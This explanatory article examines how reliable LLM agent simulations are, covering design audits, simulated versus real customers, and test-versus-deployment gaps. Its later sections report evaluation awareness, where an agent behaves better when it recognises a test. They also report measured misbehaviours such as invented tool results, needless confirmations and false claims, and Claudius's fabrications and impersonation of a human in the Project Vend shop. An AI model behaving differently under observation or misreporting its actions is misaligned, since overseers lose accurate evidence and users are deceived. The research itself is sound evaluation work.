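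GPT-4.1 failed some tasks because it dimmed the lights gradually, over two or three seconds, while the simulator checked the room as soon as the model finished. GPT-4.1 mini changed the brightness at once. When Seo and colleagues delayed the check by three seconds, GPT-4.1 went from 22 successful tasks to 31, a success rate of 62%. They had chosen an immediate check because no user had asked for a gradual change, and because other changes in the room could affect the brightness reading during a longer wait.

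A three-second wait will not suit every device. In the real home where Zhan and colleagues compared simulated passes with camera evidence, a television's reported status was still wrong more than two and a half minutes after someone switched it on. The best time to check a status is when a person or another device will act on it. An early check is right if a second device responds to a light's status within a tenth of a second, but the check can wait for a three-second fade if the light is for a person who wants a dimmer room and will hardly notice the delay.

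The choice of which period to report can also change the result. A simulated lending limit may reduce house prices in its first year but have little effect by its fifth, once buyers and banks have adapted. A modeller who reports only one of those years has made a design choice, even if every agent behaves realistically.

### Why more runs do not help

Suppose a modeller simulates the same agents under four reasonable designs, runs each 50 times, and finds cooperation rates of 20%, 35%, 60% and 85%. The standard error of each rate, which is the typical size of its random error, is at most

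√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 0.07,

or about 7 percentage points. The designs differ by 65 points. With 5,000 runs of each, the standard error would fall below 1 point, but the designs would still be about 65 points apart.

Pooling all 200 runs would hide the differences between the four designs. The pooled average is 50%, with a 95% margin of error of about 6 points either way, and none of the four designs' averages falls within that range. The margin covers only chance differences between runs of these designs, so it can't be used to predict the result of a fifth. If the modeller could treat the four as a random sample of all reasonable designs, the margin would be about 45 points.

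### How to audit a design

An audit measures how far a conclusion depends on such choices. Ye and colleagues' checklist, TRAILS (Taxonomy for Robustness Audits in LLM Simulations), lists eight kinds of change to the simulated system, such as its network, memory or model, and five kinds of change to how the same content is presented to the model, such as its layout or the order of the instructions. The modeller first states the claim and how much the result may change before the claim fails. The modeller should also choose which changes to test before seeing the results, since otherwise they could pick only those that leave the claim intact.

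The simplest audit starts from one baseline design and changes one choice at a time. Seven choices with one alternative each require only eight designs. The results show which choices matter by themselves, but they can miss effects that arise only when choices are combined. In Chupilkin's market, replacing GPT-5 with Gemini in the call market raised the achieved gain from 98.2% to 100%. Replacing the call market with the continuous auction lowered GPT-5's figure to 89.1%. If the two effects simply added up, Gemini would achieve about 91% in the auction, but it achieved 35.2%.

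Testing every combination of seven two-way choices takes 128 designs, or 3,840 runs at 30 runs each. If that is too many, testing a random sample of all the combinations is safer than combining only the choices that mattered individually, because in this example changing the model seemed harmless until the rules changed too. Ye and colleagues recommend concentrating on the choices closest to the claim and testing several families of models, since an audit with DeepSeek alone would have missed most of the effect of persona layout. For agents that learn by trial and error, the learning algorithm is another choice to test, because it can determine whether simulated sellers collude on prices.

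The report should give the lowest and highest results, the choices that produced them, and the choices that nobody tested. If the institution is deciding between two policies, the range of the difference between them is more useful than the range of each policy's score. The call market scored higher than bilateral bargaining with all four models, by between 19 and 41 percentage points, even though the scores varied widely. It was not the best of the five designs for every model, because Claude Sonnet did better in the continuous auction.

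An audit can also go out of date. Chupilkin warns that companies may change their models, so the same experiment could later give different numbers.

### Telling real effects from artefacts

Defenders of simulations usually point out that real institutions are sensitive to their rules too. They are responding to the concern that simulations are worthless if a modeller can get almost any answer by adjusting the design, as when a bullet list reduces cooperation from 98% to 23%. Li and Tao argue that the same people can behave very differently as a group under another voting rule, pricing mechanism or recommendation algorithm. A simulation whose results never changed with the rules would not help anyone choose between them.

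This reply is convincing for trading rules but not for the formatting of a persona. Li and Tao say that a sound simulation should respond to the right causes and ignore irrelevant details of the prompt. Real traders don't have a persona formatted as bullets or a table, so GPT-5.2's 75-point change has no counterpart in a real market. The reply also proves less than it seems to, because a simulation and a real institution can both be sensitive to a rule but respond to it in opposite directions.

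In the example with four designs, the meaning of the 65-point range depends on how the designs differ. If they use different settlement rules and the real institution uses the third rule, the forecast is 60%, and the other figures estimate what would happen if the institution changed its rule. If they differ only in the layout of the persona, nothing in the real institution corresponds to that difference, so the modeller cannot say whether to expect 20% or 85%.

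Wording is harder to classify because it is sometimes part of the institution. Employees read the memo announcing a new policy, and patients read the consent form. Ye and colleagues therefore treat the description of the game as a condition that may matter to people, and the layout of the persona as one that should not. For a simulated memo, the modeller should use the text that staff will receive.

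*Artificial Institutions* does not fully separate the effects of the market rules from the effects of the prompt's wording. Each prompt named the type of market and explained its rules, so the wording changed whenever the rules did. A language model may have responded partly to a phrase such as "posted-offer market", which could have appeared in economics textbooks in its training data. Replacing the name with a neutral label while keeping the rules the same would test this.

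A broader test is to write several descriptions of each rule. Suppose cooperation averages 60% under one rule and 45% under another, with five wordings of each. If results typically vary by 5 points between wordings of the same rule, the standard error of the 15-point difference is about 3 points, so chance differences in wording probably don't explain it. If they vary by 20 points, the standard error is about 13, and the difference could easily come from the wording.

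A modeller could also change the rule without changing any text, by collecting one set of sealed offers and working out the trades twice, first with the clearing rule of a call market and then by random pairing. Any difference in the trades must come from the rules, because the offers are the same. However, this measures only the rule's mechanical effect on a fixed set of offers. Agents who knew they would face a single random partner might make different offers, and measuring that response requires telling them about the rule.

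An effect that appears in all of these tests may still reflect a consistent behavior of language models that people do not share. The strongest evidence would be that real participants respond to the same rule change in the same direction and by a similar amount.

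## Simulated people compared with real ones

Several research teams have given language models and people the same task under the same rules and compared the results. When the task changes, the models' behavior often shifts in the same direction as people's. But the models' responses vary less and are more polite and cooperative, and they sometimes reproduce the published result of an experiment that appears in the training data.

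### How a language model plays a person

A language model playing a customer, depositor or colleague needs a persona, a description of the situation and a description of what the person wants. In τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, a simulated customer receives written instructions, such as to return an order, and exchanges messages with the AI agent being tested. The agent can look up and change records in a database. A conversation succeeds if the database ends in the one correct state and the agent has given the customer all the information the task requires.

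For laboratory experiments, the modeller can reuse the instructions that human participants received. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, did this for nine experiments on business decisions. In one, the participant runs a shop for 25 days and each day decides how much to stock before learning the demand, which is the sum of three dice. Each simulated participant kept a record of its own earlier rounds but did not see anyone else's.

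Simulated participants usually all come from a single model, so they differ only because of their prompts and the randomness in how the model picks each word.

### Simulated and real customers

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared τ-bench's simulated customers with real people. They first kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. Over 115 retail tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who switched simulators could therefore report a nine-point improvement without changing the agent.

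They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 in most groups, and gave each person four tasks from a set of 18, with three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty. The agent had failed the hardest tasks in all five runs with a simulated customer and succeeded at the easiest in all five. The tasks were chosen so that the simulated success rate for the whole set was 50%. With US participants the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, a transfer gap of about 5 points.

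This modest gap conceals larger errors in both directions. On the hardest tasks, where the simulated success rate was zero, the agent succeeded with 30.8% of US participants. On tasks with a simulated rate of 60%, it succeeded with only 39.0%. To stop such errors from cancelling out, Seshadri and colleagues ignore their sign and average their size:

E = Σ wᵢ |real success rateᵢ − simulated success rateᵢ|,

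where wᵢ is the share of human conversations at difficulty level i. For US participants E was 15.1 points, about three times the transfer gap. In the table, the figures for India, Kenya and Nigeria cover only people aged 18 to 34.

| Participants | Real success rate (%) | Transfer gap (points) | Average error E (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6 | −0.6 | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4 | 10.6 | 20.3 |
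| India | 46.2 | 3.8 | 18.9 |
| Kenya | 43.5 | 6.5 | 15.6 |
| Nigeria | 43.7 | 6.3 | 17.6 |

The difference between the two American dialects was statistically significant, but the differences between countries were not. Among Americans aged 55 and over, the agent succeeded 52.1% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 33.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, although the second group had only 22 people.

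Some of the error on the hardest tasks probably arises because the researchers used the same five runs to sort the tasks and to calculate their simulated scores. A task with a true simulated success rate of 20% has about a one-in-three chance (0.8⁵) of failing five times in a row, so some of the tasks that scored zero had a true rate above zero. Luck is a poor explanation for the error at the 60% level, because the average over all 115 tasks was about 68%, and further simulated runs would be more likely to raise that score than to lower it.

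Conversations with simulated customers were about as long as those with people, but their content differed. Simulated customers used expressions such as "please" and "thank you" in 39.2% of their messages, compared with 19.9% for people, and asked questions about twice as often. The researchers also read 45 failed conversations of each kind to find out who caused the failure. With simulated customers, the agent alone was responsible in 48.9% of cases and the customer in 40.0%. With people, the agent was responsible in 24.5% and the customer in 62.2%. A developer who saw only the simulated failures would concentrate on the agent's mistakes and might never design for customers who misread their instructions or do half of what the agent asks.

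The study used only one agent, which is now old, and only retail tasks, but a larger comparison found similar behaviour. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 τ-bench tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start, complained less when a conversation went wrong, and often rated the agent more favourably. According to *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026), a badly designed system can score well with a cooperative simulated user just by asking many questions. The paper proposes a simulated user that withholds information until the system behaves in a way that would make a person willing to talk.

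Simulators can do better when the modeller knows more about the users. *SimulatorArena*, a collection of 909 annotated conversations about maths tutoring and document writing, tests simulators that have a profile of each user's background and writing style. These simulators' ratings of AI assistants agreed closely with people's.

### Training against one simulated user

An agent trained against a simulated user can learn to exploit that user's habits. Suppose a customer-service agent can ask for all the details at once or one at a time. Asking for everything at once works with every well-organised customer but with only 20% of the others, while asking step by step works with 80% of both groups. If 95% of simulated customers are well organised, asking for everything at once succeeds 96% of the time, so training will favour it. If only 60% of real customers are well organised, it succeeds 68%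 of the time, while asking step by step would have succeeded 80% of the time.

In *One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough*, Yu, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) describe a failure they call simulator collapse. A language model that plays a user tends to repeat a few typical replies. An agent trained against it learns a narrow strategy for those replies, which works poorly with other simulators and with real people.

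The researchers tested two remedies on tasks involving persuasion, customer service and cooperation. The first, Verbalized Sampling, has the simulator list possible replies with their probabilities, then draws one of them. Compared with training against one ordinary simulator, it raised success with unfamiliar simulators by up to 9%. The second, Co-Training, trains the agent alongside a population of simulators that also learn, and it raised the gain to as much as 14%. A study with real users found a similar improvement. However, variety alone does not guarantee realism. For example, a diverse population of simulated customers could still include nobody who gives up halfway through a conversation.

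Developers usually train language models to be helpful assistants, which may be why the models are unusually helpful when they simulate customers. *MIMESIS* (2026) therefore describes a model trained specifically to play the user. The model is first trained on the user's side of the conversation, then rewarded for realistic behaviour. On many of the 23 tasks in one comparison, performance deteriorated early without the first stage.

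### Correct effects with the wrong spread

Zhang and colleagues tested whether simulated participants in their nine business experiments showed the effect that each experiment had found in people, and whether the simulated answers had the same distribution as the human ones. They compared the distributions using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance by which one set of answers would have to move to match the other.

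The models usually reproduced the effects seen in people, often with the right direction and statistical significance. For example, simulated sellers set higher minimum prices in auctions with more bidders, as human sellers do. But the distributions of simulated and human answers often differed considerably, even with strong commercial models. An important reason was that the simulated answers didn't have the same spread as the human ones.

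Variation matters whenever an institution plans for unusual demand. Suppose ten shop managers order from a warehouse that holds 1,100 boxes. Their orders are independent and normally distributed, with an average of 100 boxes each. If each manager's orders have a standard deviation of 40 boxes, total orders exceed the stock about 21% of the time. If simulated managers have the same average but a standard deviation of 10, their total orders exceed the stock less than 0.1% of the time. The simulation could correctly predict that a discount increases orders and still miss nearly every shortage.

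Asking the models to reason step by step moved the distributions closer together in some experiments and further apart in others. Changing the settings that control randomness helped more consistently, and sometimes let a small open model match a larger commercial one. But extra randomness doesn't reproduce lasting differences between people. A real manager who orders too much this week may do so again next week, while random errors tend to average out over time. Zhang and colleagues didn't test models built for extended reasoning, so their results may not apply to newer models.

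In other comparisons, too, simulated people's answers vary too little or in the wrong way. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, describe a number-guessing game in which GPT-4 favoured 33, 50 and 66, as people do, but chose other numbers much less often than people did. *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data* (2026) compares 15 models with seven social surveys. When the prompt contained little information about each person, the models tended to reduce a varied population to a few simplified types. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) reports that models' answers clustered around two extremes when people's answers clustered around one value, and that larger models did not reliably do better.

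Giving models more information about each person can preserve some real patterns. Lee (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, gave models people's word-for-word answers to one psychological questionnaire and had the models complete another. Lee then compared how answers to the two questionnaires were related in the simulation and among 2,058 real people. Across 139 pairs of measures, the simulated and real relationships had a correlation of 0.70 to 0.73. Most of that agreement came from matching the direction of the relationships rather than their exact strength.

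### Games with known human results

Surveys and single decisions don't show how simulated people behave once they start responding to each other. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tests these interactions with SILICA, a set of five games with published human results. Twelve open-weight models played the games in 9,115 runs.

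In one game, four players each receive 20 points per round for ten rounds and decide how much to put into a common pool. Each point in the pool returns 0.4 points to every player, so the group gets back 1.6 points but the contributor only 0.4. People usually contribute about half of their points at first and much less by the end. For this game and the two bargaining games in the table, Bin Tareaf counted a model as matching people only if its average was reliably within a margin fixed in advance. For the prisoner's dilemma, the model's cooperation rate had to fall within the range found in human studies.

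| | People | Models that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the pool, round 1 | 50% | 8 of 11 |
| Contribution to the pool, round 10 | 15% | 0 of 11 |
| Cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma | 20–50% | 0 of 12 |
| Offer when the other player can reject the split | 40% | 1 of 12 |
| Gift when the other player has no say | 28% | 0 of 12 |

Seven of the 11 models contributed more in the last round than in the first, three contributed the same, and one contributed less. A hand-written rule that bases each player's contribution on what the others give matched people much better, with contributions falling from 48% to 7%. A modeller who checked only the first round would have approved eight models, none of which matched people by the end.

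Some models also got the effect of a rule wrong. In the human experiment that SILICA uses for comparison, contributions rose when players could pay to fine each other. In four of the nine models with enough data, the same option reduced final contributions, by up to 53 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues' success with effects therefore may not carry over to repeated games, where each player reacts to the previous round.

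Bin Tareaf also tested whether models were working out their choices or repeating known results. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide 100 points, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. People often reject very low offers. In Bin Tareaf's altered version, the second player gets 40 points for rejecting, so rejecting any lower offer earns more. Only R1-Distill, the one model trained for reasoning, set its threshold correctly. Qwen3-32B rejected offers of up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, as if applying people's threshold from the ordinary game. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even one of 10 points.

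A model that passes this test may still be a poor stand-in for a person. In the ordinary game, some people give up money to reject low offers, while a model that always follows the payoffs would accept them.

SILICA grades each finding as exploratory, robust or transferable. To be transferable, a finding has to hold when the prompt and payoffs change, closely match human results, and arise in a similar way to them. No finding qualified as transferable, and only one, the tendency of a group to settle on a shared name for something, counted as robust. But the models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so the strongest current models could do better.

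### How individual errors become group errors

In *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026) examine how flaws in individual answers affect a whole simulated society. Interaction between agents can spread an error, amplify it, or push all the agents towards the same behaviour. They call this the micro-to-macro validity gap.

A simulation can get the average person about right and still make a wrong forecast if its simulated people vary too little. Suppose a bank has 100 depositors, and each withdraws their money once a certain number of others have done so, as in the threshold models that the sociologist Mark Granovetter described in 1978. If the thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the first depositor withdraws without any prompting, which sets off the second, then the third, until all 100 have withdrawn. The average threshold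 is 49.5. A simulator that gives every depositor a threshold between 45 and 55 has the average about right, but it predicts no run because nobody makes the first withdrawal.

Restoring the variety in depositors' thresholds may not be enough to predict a run. If the depositor with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the real run would stop after one withdrawal. No survey could measure thresholds that precisely, so the modeller should report how often a run occurs across many plausible sets of depositors.

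Language models trained to be agreeable may also converge in conversation on a consensus that real people would not reach. Taillandier and colleagues treat this as a possibility to test in each simulation, since agents given varied profiles may or may not remain varied.

A simulation can also match a group's overall behaviour without matching that of its individual members. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* compares nine open-weight models with people playing a prisoner's dilemma on a network. The selected model reproduced the early fall in cooperation and its later stabilisation, but did not match people consistently at finer levels of behaviour. This mismatch makes the model a weak basis for forecasting behaviour under new rules.

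### What the PIMMUR principles require

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The PIMMUR Principles*, propose six requirements for experiments with groups of language-model agents.

| Principle | Requirement | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, values and ways of thinking | All agents share one model and a generic prompt |
| Interaction | Agents respond to what particular other agents do | The prompt just reports that ten others chose option A |
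| Memory | Agents keep and update a record of what has happened | Agents only rephrase the latest message |
| Minimal control | The prompt gives only the situation and the possible actions | The prompt tells agents to show confirmation bias |
| Unawareness | Agents do not know what the experiment is testing | The instructions describe a famous experiment |
| Realism | Researchers compare the results with data from real people | Researchers compare them only with a mathematical model |

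Zhou and colleagues selected 42 studies and could assess 34, of which only three met all six PIMMUR principles. They also showed the studies' instructions to five language models, which correctly identified what the experiment was about in 47.6% of cases. When the researchers repeated five experiments under the principles, the reported group effects often disappeared or reversed.

A model that can name an experiment when asked may not use that knowledge while taking part. Changing the payoffs, as Bin Tareaf did, tests more directly whether recall affects behaviour. Keeping simulated participants unaware of the purpose also suits laboratory experiments better than simulations of some institutions. Hospital staff usually know why their managers have introduced a new procedure, so simulated staff should be told too.

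Profile and minimal control can conflict, because a detailed persona may dictate the result. If a modeller describes half of the depositors as nervous, a simulated bank run may reflect little more than the prompt. The modeller can reduce this problem by taking the mix of personas from real data.

### A simulation that emergency planners used

A simulation can help an institution without making an accurate forecast. For *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*, Li, Das and Shirado (2025) worked with a university's emergency-preparedness team from May 2024 to August 2025. The team had relied on experience, discussion and the reports it wrote after each major event. It knew about older crowd simulations but had not used them, because it doubted that they captured enough detail about the situation and the institution.

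The project simulated a graduation ceremony and eventually reached 13,000 agents, which moved through the crowd and exchanged information during various emergencies. Staff used the results to train volunteers, revise evacuation procedures and plan infrastructure. This included deciding how many volunteers to deploy, which exits to favour and how to word announcements. Even imperfect early versions were useful, because they prompted staff to explain roles and relationships that nobody had written down.

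Li and colleagues say they validated the simulator against real data during development, and they recommend starting with scenarios that staff can verify. But they do not present the emergency runs as forecasts. Matching an ordinary ceremony is not evidence that a frightened crowd would behave as the simulated one did, and a university cannot stage a real emergency to check. The simulation did change how the institution prepared, but no one has tested whether those changes would make an evacuation faster or safer.

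### Shared tests or hypotheses only

Researchers disagree about how much institutions should expect from these simulations. *Position: Time to Close The Validation Gap in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, warns that institutions may deploy unvalidated simulators where mistakes have serious consequences. It calls on researchers to stop expanding the field for now and agree on benchmarks, open data and reproducible tests.

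Wu and colleagues think that the main purpose of social simulation is to discover patterns and suggest hypotheses, not to replicate a society or predict its future. One of their reasons is that a model may seem to predict a past event only because its training data included the outcome. Removing names and dates from the prompt may not help if the model can still recognise the event. Of the 21 studies they reviewed, fewer than half examined how much the agents' behaviour varied, and most of those found less variation than among people. They argue that when agents vary less than people, researchers should limit their claims to broad patterns in the group.

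Taillandier and colleagues take a similar position but distinguish between uses. They see clear value in training exercises and serious games, accept exploratory studies that meet certain conditions, and think precise forecasts from language models alone are unsupported. They would allow research into causes only if the language model is part of a larger model with explicit rules, and they warn that such rules can make an untested account of human behaviour look more rigorous than it is.

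Shared benchmarks would make simulators easier to compare, and some already exist. *SimBench*, by Hu, Baumann and colleagues, combines 20 datasets on subjects from moral decisions to economic choices. But Bin Tareaf points out that such tests cover single responses, not interaction, and the public-goods results show that agreement with real people can disappear quickly after the first round. Lucas's objection also applies to benchmarks built from past behaviour when an institution introduces a new rule.

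Limiting simulations to generating hypotheses is sensible for a bank run or an evacuation, where nobody can try the policy on people first, but too restrictive for customer service. A developer who tests an agent on simulated customers is already making a forecast about real ones, and can check it by recruiting a few hundred people to do the same tasks.

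## Whether AI agents behave the same in tests and in live use

An AI agent might recognise that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in live use. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". An exam-style question may be enough for the agent to tell that it is not dealing with a real user. Test results could therefore be wrong even if every simulated customer behaved exactly like a real one and the simulator's dynamics, rules and scoring were right.

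### How recognition biases a result

Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 4% of the cases it takes for real work but in only 1% of those it takes for tests. It recognises 99% of simulated cases as tests and mistakes 5% of live cases for tests. Its rates of rule-breaking are then

in simulation: 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 4% = 1.03%

in live use: 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 4% = 3.85%.

The live rate is almost four times the simulated one. If the cases are otherwise alike, the transfer gap is

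G = (a − b)(m₁ − m₀),

where a and b are the shares of simulated and live cases that the agent takes for tests, m₁ is its rate of rule-breaking when it thinks it is in a test, and m₀ is its rate when it does not. The gap disappears if the agent cannot tell the two settings apart, or if it behaves the same in both. More simulated cases do not help, because each has the same bias. The bias can also run the other way, since an agent that takes a simulated business for a game may cheat more than it would with real customers.

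### How often models recognise tests

OpenAI has published rates for GPT-5.2 on three measures, using live conversations from December 2025 and January 2026 (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). The researchers asked a separate copy of the model whether each record came from a test or from live use. They searched the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working out an answer, for statements that it was in an alignment test, which checks for misconduct such as scheming or cheating. They also looked for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about oversight.

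| | Live conversations | Standard tests |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy labels the record a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| The model writes that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.20–26.80% (alignment tests only) |
| The model reasons about oversight | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |

The first row measures what the model can detect when asked, not what it notices unprompted. It relied largely on obvious formatting cues, such as a request to produce a file called solution.py. The second row probably misses some cases, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

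Recognising a test matters only if it changes a model's behaviour. Williams and colleagues had other models read the chains of thought and judge whether the model's belief that it was being tested had affected its decisions. They found an effect more often in alignment tests than in replayed real conversations. An experiment that changed only this belief would provide stronger evidence. The rates also describe one model, and newer ones may differ.

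### Replaying real conversations

Building a test from real conversations can make it harder to recognise. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes one such method, called deployment simulation. OpenAI samples recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow it to use their data, and software removes identifying details. OpenAI then cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and the unreleased candidate model writes the next reply in place of the old model's.

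An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking. A grading model with fixed instructions then checks every reply for each behaviour on the list. The forecast for each behaviour is the share of replies that show it. After the release, OpenAI runs the same grader on the new model's live conversations and compares the rates with the forecasts.

GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of live ones as tests. This makes a and b almost equal in the formula above, so recognition should cause little bias. But a replay can be inaccurate for other reasons, so OpenAI also had to check its forecasts.

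### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

The researchers registered forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour on 6 March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4 Thinking. After the release they made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the live results. They scored the April forecasts. The table gives five examples, in cases per 100,000 replies.

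| | GPT-5.2, live | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstates or invents the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asks for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Produces hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presents as true what its own reasoning indicates is not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Uses the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

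OpenAI compared the replay with a set of difficult prompts, chosen because earlier models had misbehaved on them. The comparison covered disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence, over three releases. The replay correctly predicted whether the live rate would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases (92%) where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%). Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model had failed any prompt, so the prompts predicted neither a rise nor a fall. When misaligned actions such as lying about tools are included, the replay was right in 84% of the cases with changes that large.

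The replay's advantage disappeared when rates changed less. In the other 14 disallowed-content cases, it predicted the direction of change correctly in 8, compared with 9 for the difficult prompts.

Forecasting the size of a rate is harder. The simplest forecast for GPT-5.4 is that each rate will be the same as for GPT-5.2. The replay was more accurate than this forecast for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but no better on average. It was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. A developer cannot use this pattern to choose a method, because nobody knows before the release which rates will change. The replay's forecast for the calculator trick implied a steep fall, but the rate more than tripled.

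Across several GPT-5 releases, the median error was a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. The error for the calculator trick was a factor of 21. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own live conversations. Because the users' messages matched those in live use, any remaining difference had to come from the replay's software and tools. These differences accounted for most of the largest errors, and without them the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main fault was that the replay system generated replies differently from the live service, and they have since corrected it.

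OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. For example, a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

### Public conversations and simulated tools

Outside auditors cannot replay OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to release. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Predictions from the public chats about which of two models would behave better were right 63.9% of the time, compared with about half for guessing.

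Public chat data is useful for predicting behaviour in ordinary chat but much less so for agents. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) identified the six behaviours most closely related to agents' work, such as lying about tools or promising to work in the background. The prediction errors for these were about 37 times larger than for the other behaviours. Most WildChat conversations are short, and few contain the long sequences of tool use in which such failures arise. Hiding the chain of thought from the grader, as an outside auditor would have to, made less difference, raising the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0.

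Agents pose a further problem because their actions change things outside the conversation. A coding agent may edit files and send network requests hundreds of times in one task. OpenAI cannot let an unreleased model do this on live systems, because the test could cause the harm it was meant to predict. Instead, a second language model simulates the response to each tool call. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work with Codex, its coding agent.

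The simulated tool responses were unconvincing at first. A third model, shown one real and one simulated continuation of the same task, mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the tool simulator the original record, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

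A simulation can fool a judge and still get the rates of misbehaviour wrong, and fooling the judge is weaker evidence when versions of GPT-5.4 served as both judge and simulator. Better evidence is that when GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks, it misbehaved at rates close to those in the real records. But this is the easiest case, because a model replaying its own tasks is likely to take a similar path. The original record is less useful when a new model takes a different path.

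### Why replay is harder with many agents

Replaying a ChatGPT conversation with a new model requires only one new reply, which nobody has to answer, but most multi-agent results depend on how other agents respond. Suppose a purchasing agent offered a supplier $10 a box and the supplier asked for $12. If a new model offers $8 instead, the record doesn't show how the supplier would respond.

The modeller could keep the recorded $12, but that was a response to a different offer. Stopping after the new model's first move avoids the problem but leaves the final price unknown. A language model could play the supplier, but this would reintroduce the errors of simulated users. If every agent has a new model, the modeller can't rely on any recorded reply after the first move.

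The other participants may also change how often a situation arises. Suppose a shop's old agent received 100 requests for discounts a week and granted 20 of them, while a new agent grants 60% of the same requests. A replay forecasts 60 discounts a week. But if customers notice and start making 250 requests a week, the shop will give 150. The replay measured the agent's response correctly but missed 90 of the discounts because it held the customers' behaviour fixed. Lucas's objection to forecasts of new government policies applies to new models for the same reason.

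In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve its forecasts. Those experiments concerned rates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT, where one person talks to one model, so they provide little evidence about a market or a supply chain. Williams and colleagues caution against taking their results as evidence of robustness when a new model can do things the old one could not.

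### A simulated shop and a real one

Andon Labs and Anthropic made the clearest attempt to run one multi-agent task both in simulation and in live use. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, built Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a language model runs a vending-machine business. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, then worked with Andon Labs to see how the simulated research would carry over to the physical world. In early 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office under the name Claudius. It chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service.

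The shop lost money. Claudius sold metal cubes for less than they cost and let customers talk it into discounts. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sold for $15 online, it only said it would keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It also invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, then claimed to be a person who would deliver goods wearing a blue blazer.

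Other live machines had similar results. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven machines with more than $14,000 in total sales. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly intervened. One sold $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. Another agreed to sell MacBooks for $5 each to someone posing as an Andon Labs employee, but a person had to approve purchases and no order went through. The live results therefore include human corrections, and the agents would probably have done worse without them.

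The second phase of Anthropic's trial used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, with better tools. A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive, and a third, Clothius, designed merchandise. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Discounts fell by about 80% after Cash arrived, and the number of free items halved. But Cash approved customers' requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, both of which gave up the revenue entirely.

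Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable in spite of its chief executive, Cash. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses, so it was a poor check on Claudius. The two sometimes talked all night, and their messages drifted from business to "eternal transcendence". Andon Labs saw agents' language escalate in this way until the agents stopped using their tools efficiently. Another agent, Clothius, was more successful, partly because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's. Requiring Claudius to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price also helped.

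The cause of the improvement is hard to identify because the models, tools, instructions and customers' behavior all changed. Anthropic's staff had begun to tire of pressing for discounts, which would have raised profits even if Claudius had stayed the same. The system faced new adversarial customers when Anthropic let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test it. Futurism reports that the newspaper's shop, run by two agents with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

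### Which live failures the simulation showed

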